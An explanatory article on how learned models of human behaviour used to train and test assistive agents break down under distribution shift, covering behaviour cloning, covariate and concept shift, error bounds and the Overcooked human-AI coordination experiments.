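# Distribution shift in learned models of human behaviour used by assistive agents

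## What is a learned human model, and what does an assistant use it for?

An assistive agent is a robot or computer program that helps a person with a task. To build a kitchen robot, for example, its makers might record people cooking with no robot in the room and use the recordings to fit a program that predicts a cook's next move. If the soup is ready and a clean plate is within reach, the program predicts that the cook will probably pick up the plate. The makers then train the robot in a simulated kitchen where this program, a learned human model, stands in for the cook. A human model is any predictor of what a person will do in a given situation that an assistant uses in training or planning, whether it is learned from data or built by hand. Problems arise when the robot starts working with real cooks and changes the situations they face, because the model then has to predict behaviour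 in situations that the recordings do not contain.

### The two-player decision process

The usual way to describe such a kitchen comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. A *state* is everything about the present situation that matters for what happens next: where the cook and the robot stand, what each is holding, how long the soup has been on. An *action* is one choice at one moment, such as a step to the left. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. *Reward* is a number that the designer attaches to what happens, say 20 points for every soup served. (Some designs replace the points with an estimate of the person's empowerment, a measure of how far a person's actions can determine what happens next.)

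With two decision-makers the next state depends on what both of them do. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, define the two-player cooperative version by its set of states, its set of actions, a transition function, a shared reward, a distribution over starting states and a number of steps. Write a for the assistant's action and b for the person's. The transition function P(s′ | s, a, b) gives the probability that state s leads to state s′ when the two act together, and r(s, a, b) is the reward, one number for both of them. If the assistant follows policy π and the person follows policy h, the pair's expected total is

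J(π, h) = E( Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ) ),

where the sum runs over the time steps and E averages over chance in the kitchen and in the two policies. The assistant's designer controls π. The person supplies h, and nobody can write h down.

In many real tasks the assistant does not know the reward either. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies this harder case, called an *assistance game*, in the building game Minecraft. The person sees a blueprint of a house but the assistant does not, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The assistant has to infer the goal from what the person does, so it also needs the human model to predict how people with different goals behave.

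### Behaviour cloning

A simple way to approximate h is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a policy, called a *clone*, to predict recorded actions from recorded states. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) shows each step of a procedure that became a template for much later work.

The researchers recorded pairs of online workers playing a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game about two cooks making soup. After discarding games that were too short or very badly played, they had 12 to 17 games for each of five kitchen layouts. They split every game into two records, one per player, so that each moment gave two examples of the form "in this state, this player did that". This produced about 36,000 examples per layout, which is few for a neural network. To help the network learn from so few examples,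 they described each state with 64 hand-picked numbers, including the distances to the other player, the nearest onion and the nearest pot, instead of a full description of the kitchen.

Next comes fitting. The network takes a state and puts out a probability for each of six actions: four directions, waiting, and "interact". Training adjusts the network to lower the cross-entropy, which over N examples is

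L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log ĥ(bᵢ | sᵢ),

where ĥ(bᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the clone gave to the action the person actually took. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.8 on the right action costs 0.22, and a probability of 0.05 costs 3.0. A network that knows nothing and gives every action one sixth pays 1.79 each time. The average is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so if cooks in some state go left seven times in ten, the ideal clone goes left with probability 0.7. It copies detours and dithering along with skill, which is what a human model ought to do.

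The last step is to test the network on recordings it has not seen. Carroll and colleagues trained on 85% of the data and held back 15%. If the network starts to memorise its training examples, the cross-entropy keeps falling on the training data but rises on the held-out data, which signals that training should stop. Both sets of games have the same sort of players and no assistant, so this test covers only familiar situations.

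Held-out cross-entropy can be a misleading measure of how well a clone plays. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, fitted clones to games played by a simulated person across many kitchen layouts. They started some networks from random weights and others from the weights of an agent that already played well. The two kinds of clone had almost the same held-out cross-entropy. But when each was paired with a copy of itself on the test layouts, the clone that started from random weights never delivered a soup, while the other played closer to the simulated person's level. The failed clone had scored well largely by predicting "wait", which is what people do in this game around 55% of the time. Carroll and colleagues had earlier seen a milder version of the problem, in which clones sometimes walked into each other indefinitely. They added a rule that made a clone move at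 random after three steps on the same spot.

### From clone to best response

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, a 2025 paper on unfamiliar teammates, divides the job of helping into predicting the partner and choosing actions that advance the shared goal. Behaviour cloning supplies a prediction. To get from there to a choice, Carroll and colleagues put the clone into the simulated kitchen and treated its moves as part of the environment, on a par with soup that takes 20 steps to cook. From the assistant's side there is then only one decision-maker left, in a world with the transition function

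P̂(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b ĥ(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b).

The probability of reaching s′ is a sum over the actions the person might take, where each term is the clone's probability for that action times the probability that it and the assistant's action together lead to s′. The reward is averaged in the same way. This leaves an ordinary single-agent problem, to which standard methods apply. Garrido-Merchán (2026) states in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that when the partner's policy h is fixed, the optimal policy of the single-agent problem is a *best response*, a policy π that maximizes J(π, h) for that h.

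For example, a soup may need one more onion and a plate, and the cook and robot score a point if they fetch different things. The clone predicts a 70% chance that the cook will go for the plate. Under that prediction, fetching the onion earns 0.7 points on average and fetching the plate earns 0.3, so the robot's best response is to fetch the onion. If real cooks in that situation go for the plate only 20% of the time, the robot has calculated correctly from a wrong prediction, and it earns 0.2 points on average when fetching the plate would have earned 0.8.

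Garrido-Merchán's result requires the partner's policy to stay fixed. If it changes while the assistant learns, the assistant's single-agent problem changes too, and the usual guarantees no longer hold. A frozen clone meets this condition, but people adapt. Carroll and colleagues saw players learn an agent's habits during a game and get out of its way. An assistant trained only with a frozen clone cannot learn to make use of this adaptation.

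Two families of methods look for the best response. In reinforcement learning, the assistant plays many simulated games with the clone and becomes more likely to take actions that led to more reward. In planning, a search procedure looks ahead from the current state, uses the human model to predict what the person will do at each step, and picks the action whose predicted consequences score best. Neither is guaranteed to find the best response. When Carroll and colleagues trained an agent with a competent clone from the start, the agent tended to leave the cooking to the clone on most layouts. They got better results by training the agent with copies of itself at first and introducing the clone gradually.

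### Self-play, the alternative without data

*Self-play* trains an agent with copies of itself and needs no recordings of human behaviour. Yang and colleagues describe the finished agent as a best response to itself. When the agent is used as an assistant, its human model is in effect its own policy, so it suits a partner who would act as it does.

Self-play has a strong record in competitive games. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, credits it with breakthroughs in StarCraft and poker, and describes programs that teach themselves chess and Go and beat world champions. A wrong guess about the opponent does little harm in such games, and Carroll and colleagues explain why with two tiny examples. In the competitive game, the program picks the branch where a perfect opponent would hold it to 3 points, but the human opponent blunders and the program gets 7. In the cooperative game, the program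 picks the branch that leads to 8 points if the partner plays perfectly, but the human partner slips and both get 1. The program benefits from an opponent's mistakes but shares the loss from a partner's, and that loss is larger when the program has counted on perfect play.

Partners differ in more than skill. For example, two people meeting in a corridor can pass on either side. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) uses this sort of case to show a limitation of self-play. An agent trained only with copies of itself can settle on one side and never learn what to do with a partner who prefers the other.

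The Minecraft study by Laidlaw and colleagues shows how far people are from ideal players. It tested how well several human models predicted people building alone. Two models that had learned only to build efficiently, without any human data, had cross-entropies of 12.23 and 6.85. The best clone, fitted to just 18 recorded sessions with five people, had a lower (better) cross-entropy of 1.89. The efficient models also built much faster than the participants.

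### Why real people cannot fill the role

Training the assistant with real people instead would take too many hours of play. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, an Overcooked study from 2023, puts one minute of human play at about 400 time steps. In one of the 2019 experiments by Carroll and colleagues, agents trained for 5 to 11 million steps each, or roughly 200 to 460 hours at that pace. The recordings used to train their clones of human players took about 45 minutes of play per layout.

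Training runs have since grown longer. Zhang and colleagues train each agent for 3 billion steps, which takes about a day in a simulator running some 30,000 steps a second. A person would need 125,000 hours, or about 14 years without a break. At the $19.46 an hour that the researchers paid their participants, that would cost about $2.4 million per agent. Real people can supply recordings and final tests, but the developer needs a substitute for them in everything between.

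### Three uses of a human model

A human model can serve as a training partner for the assistant, a predictor inside a planner, or a substitute for real people in testing. The same model error causes different problems in each use.

When the human model serves as a training partner, it shapes the assistant's policy, and the assistant learns habits from the model's mistakes. The assistant keeps those habits after training, when the model is no longer in use. Correcting the model later doesn't remove them, so the developer has to retrain the assistant.

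A planner uses the model at every decision. A wrong prediction spoils the plan made from it and can do so again whenever the situation recurs, but a developer can change the assistant's behaviour immediately by replacing the model. Carroll and colleagues used the same kind of clone both for planning and for training an agent, and tested both approaches with a second clone fitted to different games. The agent trained with a clone did clearly better than self-play agents. The planner did well when it had the test partner's exact policy, but when it planned with a clone, it often got stuck in loops with its partner until time ran out. The comparison is somewhat unfair to planning because the researchers had removed all randomness from the clones to keep the search tractable, and occasional random steps break loops.

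That second clone was a *human proxy*, a simulated person used in place of real people to test an agent. Proxies are cheap and can play any number of games, and every developer can test against the same one. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built proxies for the card game Hanabi from more than 100,000 human games and offer them as standard teammates, with 1,000 games per entry. Because clones alone cope badly with unfamiliar positions, they trained theirs further by self-play, with a penalty for departing from human style. Strouse and colleagues used a proxy to help decide which agents to test with people. An error in a proxy distorts the evaluation of an assistant without changing the assistant itself, so a good assistant may be rejected or a bad one released to real users.

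The usual precaution is to fit the proxy to separate recordings. Zhang and colleagues fit one clone to 70% of the human games and another to the remaining 30%, and use the second only for testing. This stops an assistant from scoring well merely because it trained with the same clone that is used to test it. It does not help with situations missing from both sets, and two clones fitted to the same kind of games by the same method will tend to miss the same things. Carroll and colleagues thought their own two clones were in all likelihood closer to each other than to a real person. Researchers therefore still run a final test with human participants, as in *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), where a test with a fixed clone comes before a study with people.

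The Minecraft assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues uses a human model in all three ways. It trained with a model that combines behavioural cloning with a search procedure, and it learned to predict that model's actions so that it could plan ahead. In the main simulated comparison, it worked with the same model again and built about 26% of each house. Mistakes in the model could not have made the assistant fail in that comparison, because it had adapted to them in training. The researchers also tested assistants with human models that the assistants had not trained with, and then with real participants. The participants rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper.

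## Why do assistants bring about situations their human model has never seen?

A kitchen robot's human model learns from recordings of people cooking alone or with other people. Training rewards the robot for serving soup, not for acting like a human partner, so it may carry plates to the counter before anyone needs them, fill both pots at once, or wait in a corner where no human cook would stand. The person cooking with it then faces full counters, busy pots and blocked paths that seldom or never came up when two people cooked together.

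Yang and colleagues expect that whenever a developer trains an assistant as a best response to a human model, the assistant and the model will reach a different distribution of states than people do when they play together, partly because the assistant gains by exploiting the model's errors. But even an assistant that exploited no errors would change the cook's situation by being useful in a new way.

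### Three sources of error

A clone can leave the recorded states even without an assistant. In a simulation, its actions affect the next state, so a mistake changes the state from which it must predict next. If real cooks never stop in front of the serving counter with an onion in hand, the recordings contain no example of how to continue from there. A clone that stops there by mistake has to guess, and a bad guess can take it further from anything in the data. More recordings of the same kind reduce this problem, because a clone that makes fewer mistakes in familiar states leaves them less often.

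*Covariate shift* is a change in the state distribution (how often each state occurs when two given policies act together) while the person's response in each state stays the same. For example, a cook picks up a clean plate that the assistant has put beside the pot, and would have done the same if a human partner had put it there. Human partners hardly ever did, so the clone's training data contains few such moments.

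*Concept shift* means that the person's response to the same state changes. For example, when the soup is nearly done, a cook with a human partner goes to fetch a plate. After an hour with a robot that always fetches the plates, the same cook in the same position goes for the next onion. Carroll and colleagues observed this in Overcooked players, who learned to get out of an agent's way by keeping a corner clear for it, which a frozen clone cannot learn to do.

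In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for reinforcement learning in general. They separate poor data coverage, which a new policy can cause even if the environment stays the same, from a change in one of the mechanisms that generate the data. The person is part of the assistant's environment, so covariate shift is a coverage problem and concept shift is a change of mechanism. They also classify changes by whether they happen between training and deployment, during use, or both. Concept shift can happen at both times, since people may treat a robot differently from the start and then keep changing as they learn how it behaves.

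Whether a change counts as covariate or concept shift depends on what the designer includes in the state. If the state includes whether the partner is a robot, then "soup nearly done, robot partner" is a new state with no recordings, and the cook's new habit counts as covariate shift. The Overcooked clones receive only the current positions and objects, so for them the same habit is concept shift. In either case, the old recordings don't help predict the new habit.

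When an assistant does badly with real people, a developer cannot tell from its score which problem is to blame, but can check for each one separately. If two clones playing together drift into states that two people rarely visit, the clone's own mistakes are causing the drift. To check for covariate shift, the developer can set up the states that occur with the assistant, put two people in them, and compare their actions with the clone's predictions. To check for concept shift, the developer can compare what people do in the same familiar states with and without the assistant.

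### The arithmetic of a rearranged kitchen

Suppose that 99% of the moments in the recordings show the kitchen in its familiar order, and 1% show it rearranged, with plates and onions in unusual places. The clone predicts the wrong action 2% of the time in familiar states and 40% of the time in rearranged ones. On held-out recordings its error is

0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.0238,

or about 2.4%. Then the robot starts work and keeps moving things to where they save time, so that 60% of moments are now rearranged. The error becomes

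0.40 × 0.02 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.248,

or 24.8%. The clone and the cook are exactly as before. Only the weights have changed: rearranged states count 60 times as much as they did in the held-out test. The weakness was there all along, but it added just 0.4 percentage points to the average, and a developer who looked at the two kinds of state separately would have noticed it.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) describes the same problem in learned simulators in general. A model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition, which a policy can then visit repeatedly.

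In this version of the example, more recordings of the old kind would help, but slowly. A data set of 36,000 examples, the size that Carroll and colleagues had for each layout, would contain about 360 rearranged moments. The sampling error of an estimated frequency shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many. To do that, the developer would have to record another 108,000 moments, of which only about 1,080 would be useful.

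If the recordings contained no rearranged states, the held-out error would fall to 2% and the clone would look better than before. But its error in rearranged states could be anything from 0 to 100%, because the recordings would contain no information about them. With the robot at work, the overall error could be anything from 0.8% to 60.8%.

A clone's behaviour in an unrecorded state depends on how the developer built the clone. The simplest kind counts how often each action followed each state, and gives all actions equal probability in a state it has no counts for. A neural network extrapolates from states with similar inputs. This can work well, since a cook who needs a plate will probably reach for one wherever it is, but the developer cannot use the old recordings to check the guess.

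Two cooks might behave identically in every familiar state but differently when the robot has moved the plates to another counter, where one looks for them and the other waits for the robot to hand one over. Recordings of these cooks with human partners have the same statistics however long they run, so no learning method can tell from them which cook the robot will meet, and a robot that suits one will fail the other.

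Concept shift also adds errors in familiar states. Suppose the cook, now used to the robot, does something new in 10% of familiar moments, all of which the clone used to predict correctly. The error in familiar states rises from 2% to 12%, and the overall error from 24.8% to 28.8%. Recording more cooks without a robot would not remove these added errors, because even a clone that had learned the old habit perfectly would be wrong in those moments.

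### How wrong can the predicted return be?

Wrong predictions matter to the designer when they lead to a wrong estimate of the *return*, the total reward over a game. The simulation pairs the assistant π with the human model ĥ and predicts a return of J(π, ĥ), while the assistant and the real human h get J(π, h). A standard result bounds the gap between these two returns.

The result needs a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The *total variation distance*, as *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) defines it, is half the sum of the absolute differences. For the person and the clone in state s it is

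D(s) = ½ Σ_b | h(b | s) − ĥ(b | s) |.

The distance is 0 when the two give every action the same probability, and 1 when they have no action in common. For the clone that predicted 70% of cooks would go for the plate when only 20% did, the distance is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. If a person always does the same thing in a given state, D(s) is the clone's probability of a wrong action, so the error rates in the kitchen example can also be used as distances.

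If the reward at each of T steps lies between 0 and 1, then

| J(π, h) − J(π, ĥ) | ≤ T · Σₜ E[ D(sₜ) ],

where the sum runs over the T steps, and E averages over the states sₜ that the real person reaches at step t together with assistant π.

The proof compares whole games. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) splits the general version, the simulation lemma, into two parts, and the same split works here.

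1. A whole game is a sequence of states and actions, and its return lies between 0 and T. The real person and the clone each produce a probability distribution over such games. If the total variation distance between these two distributions is Δ, the expected returns differ by at most T × Δ, because the distributions agree on all but a share Δ of the probability, and each game in that share can change the return by at most T.

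2. It remains to limit Δ. A lemma in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) covers two distributions over pairs (x, y). Their distance is at most the distance between the distributions of x, plus the expected distance between the distributions of y given x. Take x to be the game so far and y to be the next event, and apply the lemma from the first step to the last. The starting state, the assistant's policy and the physics of the kitchen are the same with the person as with the clone, so they contribute nothing. Each human action contributes E[D(sₜ)]. So Δ is at most the sum of these terms over T steps, and multiplying by T gives the bound.

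E[D(sₜ)] is an average over states that occur with the assistant, whereas held-out error is an average over recorded states, so held-out error can't replace it in the formula. The error with the assistant is at most the held-out error times the largest ratio between how often a state occurs with the assistant and how often it occurs in the recordings. In the kitchen this ratio is 60, which gives a bound of 60 × 2.4% = 144%, and that is no use because the error can't exceed 100% anyway. If the recordings contain no rearranged states, the ratio is infinite.

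*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that instead averages over states the policy reaches inside the learned model. Swapping the person and the clone in the proof above gives this version. Simulated states are easy to generate, but the developer still has to find out what real people would do in them.

The bound is a weak guarantee. Two returns between 0 and T can't differ by more than T, so the bound is informative only when the average distance is below 1/T. In an Overcooked game of 400 steps, that means below 0.25%. Actual losses can be much smaller than the bound because many wrong predictions don't affect the return. If a cook goes up and then left where the clone predicted left and then up, the soup usually arrives at the same time. Dann and colleagues give the example of a room with a television showing static. A simulator that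 leaves out the static is poor at predicting what happens in the room, but it can be perfect for choosing a policy.

The bound covers one assistant at a time, while a developer wants to know how much better another assistant could have been. Let π̂ be the best response to the clone and π* the best response to the real person. Because π̂ does at least as well as π* with the clone,

J(π*, h) − J(π̂, h) ≤ | J(π*, h) − J(π*, ĥ) | + | J(π̂, h) − J(π̂, ĥ) |.

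The model therefore has to be accurate both in the states that the chosen assistant reaches and in those that a better assistant would have reached. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that cooks ignore plates laid out for them. The robot then learns not to lay out plates, and nobody who watches the finished robot will see the mistake, because the robot never lays one out. Dann and colleagues propose judging a simulator by its largest error in predicted return over all the policies of interest.

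Concept shift fits into the same formula. Write h_π for the way the person responds when working with assistant π. The distance that matters is now the one between h_π and the clone, which is at most

(distance from h_π to h) + (distance from h to ĥ).

Recordings made without the assistant can bring ĥ closer to h, but only in the states they cover. Collecting more of them does not change the distance from h_π to h.

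### Compounding error

The best-known theory of this kind of shift comes from imitation learning, where the model of the human is itself the finished product, such as a program that steers a car as a human driver would. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out that such a program influences the states on which it will be tested, whereas ordinary supervised learning assumes no such influence. If the human driver stays in the middle of the road, the training data contains no examples of getting back from the verge, so when the program drifts towards the verge, it makes more mistakes and drifts further.

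Suppose the program picks a different action from the expert with probability ε, averaged over the states the expert visits, and each step incurs a loss between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the program's total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate this result and note that the bound is tight, meaning that on some tasks the extra loss does grow with the square of T. If mistakes did not compound, the extra loss would be only about Tε. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra loss can reach 10 with compounding, compared with about 0.1 without it.

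The larger figure comes from the worst case. With an average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the program makes an expected 0.1 mistakes per run along the expert's path. In the worst case, these all fall on the first step, so the program goes wrong immediately in 10% of runs and never recovers. Each of those runs has the full loss of 100, so the average loss over all runs is 10. If the mistakes are instead spread evenly over the run, the first one comes halfway through on average, and the expected loss is about 5. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen from sequence prediction, and his formula gives 4.7 mistakes for the same run length and error rate.

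Ross and colleagues prove that the extra loss is at most uTε, where ε is the error in the states that the *learned* policy visits and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over right after it. When the expert can repair the damage at once, u is about 1 and the extra loss is at most 0.1. When a single mistake ruins the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again. Getting the smaller figure therefore requires a task in which mistakes can be repaired quickly and a program that is accurate in the states it actually reaches. To improve that accuracy, Ross and colleagues collect the expert's actions in those states, a method called data aggregation. In a kitchen, a step in the wrong direction wastes a moment, but a cook and a robot that block each other in a corridor can waste the rest of the game.

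The return-error bound contains the same T² because it multiplies T by a sum of T distances, which equals T² times their average. In Ross and Bagnell's setting, the average is over the expert's own states, so a held-out test measures the right quantity and the only problem is that T² multiplies it. With an assistant, the quantity itself changes, as it did in the kitchen, where it rose from 2.4% to 24.8%.

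### When does the quadratic growth occur?

For more than a decade many researchers took the T² as a basic weakness of behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it often does not apply. They studied cloning with cross-entropy and made three assumptions: the expert always takes the same action in the same state, a single set of parameters serves all time steps, and the class of policies that the network can represent contains the expert's true policy. Under these conditions the expected loss is at most

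8R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n,

where R is the largest possible return, |Π| is the number of policies in the class, n is the number of recorded runs, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 recorded runs and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 1.4% of the largest possible return, for runs of any length. If each step is worth up to 1 point, R equals T, and the loss grows in proportion to T instead of T².

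The older analysis counted mistakes per step and assumed that each one could lose the reward for the rest of the run. Foster and colleagues instead look at the chance that the clone and the expert disagree anywhere in a run. A run loses no reward if they never disagree, and at most R if they do. Both pass through the same states until they first disagree, so this chance is the same whether the expert or the clone is in control, and the change of states adds no extra factor. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clone's shortfall, as a share of the possible reward, did not grow in longer runs. The older T²ε result still holds when only the clone's error per step is known.

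Human models often fail to meet these conditions, because people do not always take the same action in the same state. Foster and colleagues prove that when experts act partly at random and up to 1 point is at stake in each step, the number of recorded runs needed for a given accuracy can still grow with the square of T. It grows in proportion to T only under further conditions, chiefly that no single action matters too much.

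The assumption that the network can represent the true policy is doubtful too. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when it is false in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. It can be false, for example, when the expert's choices depend on the whole history but the model receives only the current state. This applies to the Overcooked clones, because players learn as they go. Rohatgi and colleagues measure error by a squared distance between whole runs. They show cases where the best policy in the class is within ε² of the expert, but cross-entropy training finds one whose error is of order ε² × T. If ε² = 0.0001 and T = 100, the best policy's error is at most 0.0001, while the trained policy's is roughly 0.01.

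Neither more data nor a small change to the loss removes this growth. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that it can reach a factor of order T for every method that sums a loss over steps. A different kind of estimator avoids it in principle but is impractical to compute. They also show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can eliminate the growth entirely for one simple class of models.

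These cloning results all assume that the clone is tested in the environment where the expert was recorded. For a human model, that environment includes the partner, and deployment replaces the partner. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of such a replacement in games between two opponents, using recordings of two experts who each play a best response to the other. One step of the analysis bounds the error in a player's predicted value by the expected total variation distance over the states that the player's real policy reaches with the *new* partner. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) gives a bound of similar form for games with a fixed number of steps.

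Freihaut and colleagues then prove that the coverage condition is unavoidable. For any method that learns from fixed recordings, there is a game in which the learned policies remain badly exploitable, even with unlimited recordings and full knowledge of the game's rules. The experts in that game never enter certain states, and an opponent can steer the learned policy into them. Freihaut and colleagues also ran a small version of the game and varied how well the recordings covered the important states. Cloning failed completely without coverage, but with good coverage it could need less data than their own method, which asks the experts for advice during learning.

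The impossibility proof is for opponents, but the limit on one player's error does not depend on the players having opposed interests. The example of the two cooks who differ only in a rearranged kitchen shows that a cooperative assistant can fail for the same reason. An assistant could avoid covariate shift altogether by acting exactly like the human partner in the recordings, because every state would then occur as often as it did in them. But it would be no more useful than that partner, so a developer who wants a more helpful assistant has to accept some shift.

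## What happened when agents trained for a cooking game met human partners?

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of Overcooked to measure how much worse an assistant performs when its training partner does not behave like a person. They trained some agents without human data and others with a clone, a model that imitates human players. They tested the agents with a second clone, then had 60 people play with three of the agents. The agent trained with a clone did best overall, but it had no clear lead in the two kitchens where the clone was a poor model of people.

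### The game and its five kitchens

Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. To serve a soup they put three onions in a pot, let it cook for 20 time steps, put the soup on a plate and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup earns the team 20 points, and a test game lasts 400 steps. Onions and plates never run out, but the cooks can't walk through each other, and each soup takes several trips. Each layout makes a different kind of cooperation difficult:

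- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily bump into each other.
- In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is better placed to fill the pots and the other to serve the soup, so the team does best if each takes the job that suits their side.
- Coordination Ring is a narrow loop. Both cooks have to get between its bottom left and top right corners, which works only if they agree on a direction.
- Forced Coordination puts the cooks in separate areas. They can't collide, but neither can serve a soup alone, so they have to pass things over a counter.
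- Counter Circuit has a long way round a central counter. It is quicker to pass onions across the counter than to carry them, but players have to discover this.

In Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination it matters which cook the agent controls, so the researchers tested both positions.

### Floors and ceilings

Carroll and colleagues expected self-play to work worse with human partners than against human opponents. In their two small examples, an opponent's mistake raised the agent's score from an expected 3 points to 7, while a partner's mistake lowered it from an expected 8 points to 1.

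The numbers 3 and 8 have different meanings. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program that plans for the worst case secures

v = max_π min_h J(π, h),

and whatever the opponent does, it gets at least v. When both players share the reward, a program that plans for an ideal partner aims for

w = max_π max_h J(π, h),

and no partner can give it more than w. So the 3 points are a floor and the 8 points are a ceiling.

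Agents that train together can also settle on signals that nobody else understands. Carroll and colleagues mention Hanabi agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to tell a partner that the newest card was playable, which a human partner would not guess.

### How the researchers set up the comparison

The recorded human games lasted around 1,200 steps each. The researchers had thrown out games that scored below roughly what one person could manage alone, for example under 220 points in Cramped Room. This removed uncooperative players, but also examples of teams in serious trouble.

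The researchers randomly split the remaining games into two halves, fitted five clones to each half, and chose one from each half by hand. They used one clone for training and the other as the test proxy. They picked a proxy that scored slightly higher than the training clone because they expected any clone to play somewhat worse than the person it copies.

When the researchers paired clones with copies of themselves, most scored about as well as average human players in the first three layouts, but much lower in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. The training clone's flaws in those two layouts were therefore visible before any agent had trained with it.

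| Agent | How it chooses its actions |
|---|---|
| Self-play | Reinforcement learning with copies of itself |
| Population-based training | Reinforcement learning in a group of three agents |
| Imitation | The training clone itself, used as the assistant |
| Clone-trained | Reinforcement learning, at first in self-play on most layouts, then with the training clone |
| Coupled planner | Plans the best joint moves for both cooks and replans after every step |
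| Clone-based planner | Plans its own moves around the training clone's predicted moves |
| Gold standard | Reinforcement learning or planning with the test proxy itself |

In population-based training, the researchers repeatedly replaced the weakest agent with a copy of the strongest and changed some of the copy's training settings. The gold standard shows how much an agent could score with this particular proxy if it had access to the proxy's policy. It is not a realistic assistant, since no developer has an exact model of the user.

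### Results with the simulated partner

Self-play and population-trained agents scored very well when paired with agents like themselves, but far worse with the proxy. They struggled to match the imitation agent, which copies people and is not trained to score points. The clone-trained agent beat all three overall and came closer to the gold standard.

The proxy plays worse than a trained agent, so some drop in score was inevitable. But the gold-standard agent scored much higher with the same proxy than the self-play agent did, so most of that difference must come from the self-play agent's own habits.

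The coupled planner outscored the learned agents when it played with itself, but it did badly with the proxy, largely because it planned for a partner that moved optimally and the proxy was much slower. The clone-based planner often scored little or nothing because it got stuck in loops with the proxy.

In these runs, every clone always took its most probable action, and Carroll and colleagues attribute the loops to this determinism. If the planner and the proxy block each other, and each always responds to a given state in the same way, the state never changes. The planning runs also covered only two layouts and lasted 100 steps, and the researchers multiplied the scores by four to compare them with the other results. A loop near the start of a short run therefore counted as the loss of a full game. The experiment shows that a planner with a slightly wrong human model *can* fail completely,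 but it doesn't measure how often this would happen with people, who vary their behaviour when they are stuck.

Herben (2023) tried to reproduce the planner results in a bachelor's thesis, *The Effects of Heuristic Optimisations on Planning Algorithms Within Cooperative AI*, and also got different numbers. Herben reran the published code with both new clones and the original ones. In most of these runs, the clone-based planner did about as well as the planner that had the proxy's exact policy. The coupled planner scored zero in one position in Cramped Room because the search ignored counters to save time. When both cooks were holding an onion and the pot was full, the planner had no way to put its onion down.

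Herben then let the coupled planner use counters, and it began dropping things on them whenever it had to wait. In one run the counters filled up, and the proxy picked up a soup and got stuck in a loop in front of the serving counter. The team scored 20 points, compared with 180 to 220 for versions of the planner that ignored counters. Herben thinks the full counters probably created a state that the proxy had never seen in training. This is plausible, because the proxy's inputs include whether there is an empty counter next to it. Although this is a single run, it has all the parts of covariate shift, since the assistant changed the kitchen and the proxy then stopped behaving like a person. A real cook would have served the soup, so the low score is due more to the proxy's failure than to the planner's.

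### The study with 60 people

Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people online, aged 20 to 59. Each person played all five layouts with one kind of agent: self-play, population-trained or clone-trained. The clone-trained agent scored highest in three layouts and about the same as the better of the other two agents in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. In some cases it scored significantly more with a person than two people scored together.

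An analysis of variance, which compares differences between groups with variation within them, showed a significant effect of agent type (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). In pairwise comparisons, the clone-trained agent did significantly better than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01).

These figures leave out 41 games that the researchers removed after looking through the data: 15 with the population-trained agent, 11 with self-play and 15 with the clone-trained agent. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early. In many others, people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. The researchers guessed that these participants, who knew they were playing with an AI, wanted to see where it would fail.

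With the excluded data restored, the clone-trained agent's advantage over the self-play agent fell just short of significance (p = .06), while its advantage over the population-trained agent remained significant (p < .01). The paper also reports p < .01 for the overall test, but F(2,250) = 4.10 corresponds to p ≈ .018. The exclusions removed a similar number of games for each agent, so they did not obviously favour any of them. Still, people who test a new robot's limits are real users, and recordings of two people cooking together contain little of that behaviour. Excluding them made the remaining participants more like the players whose recordings trained the clone.

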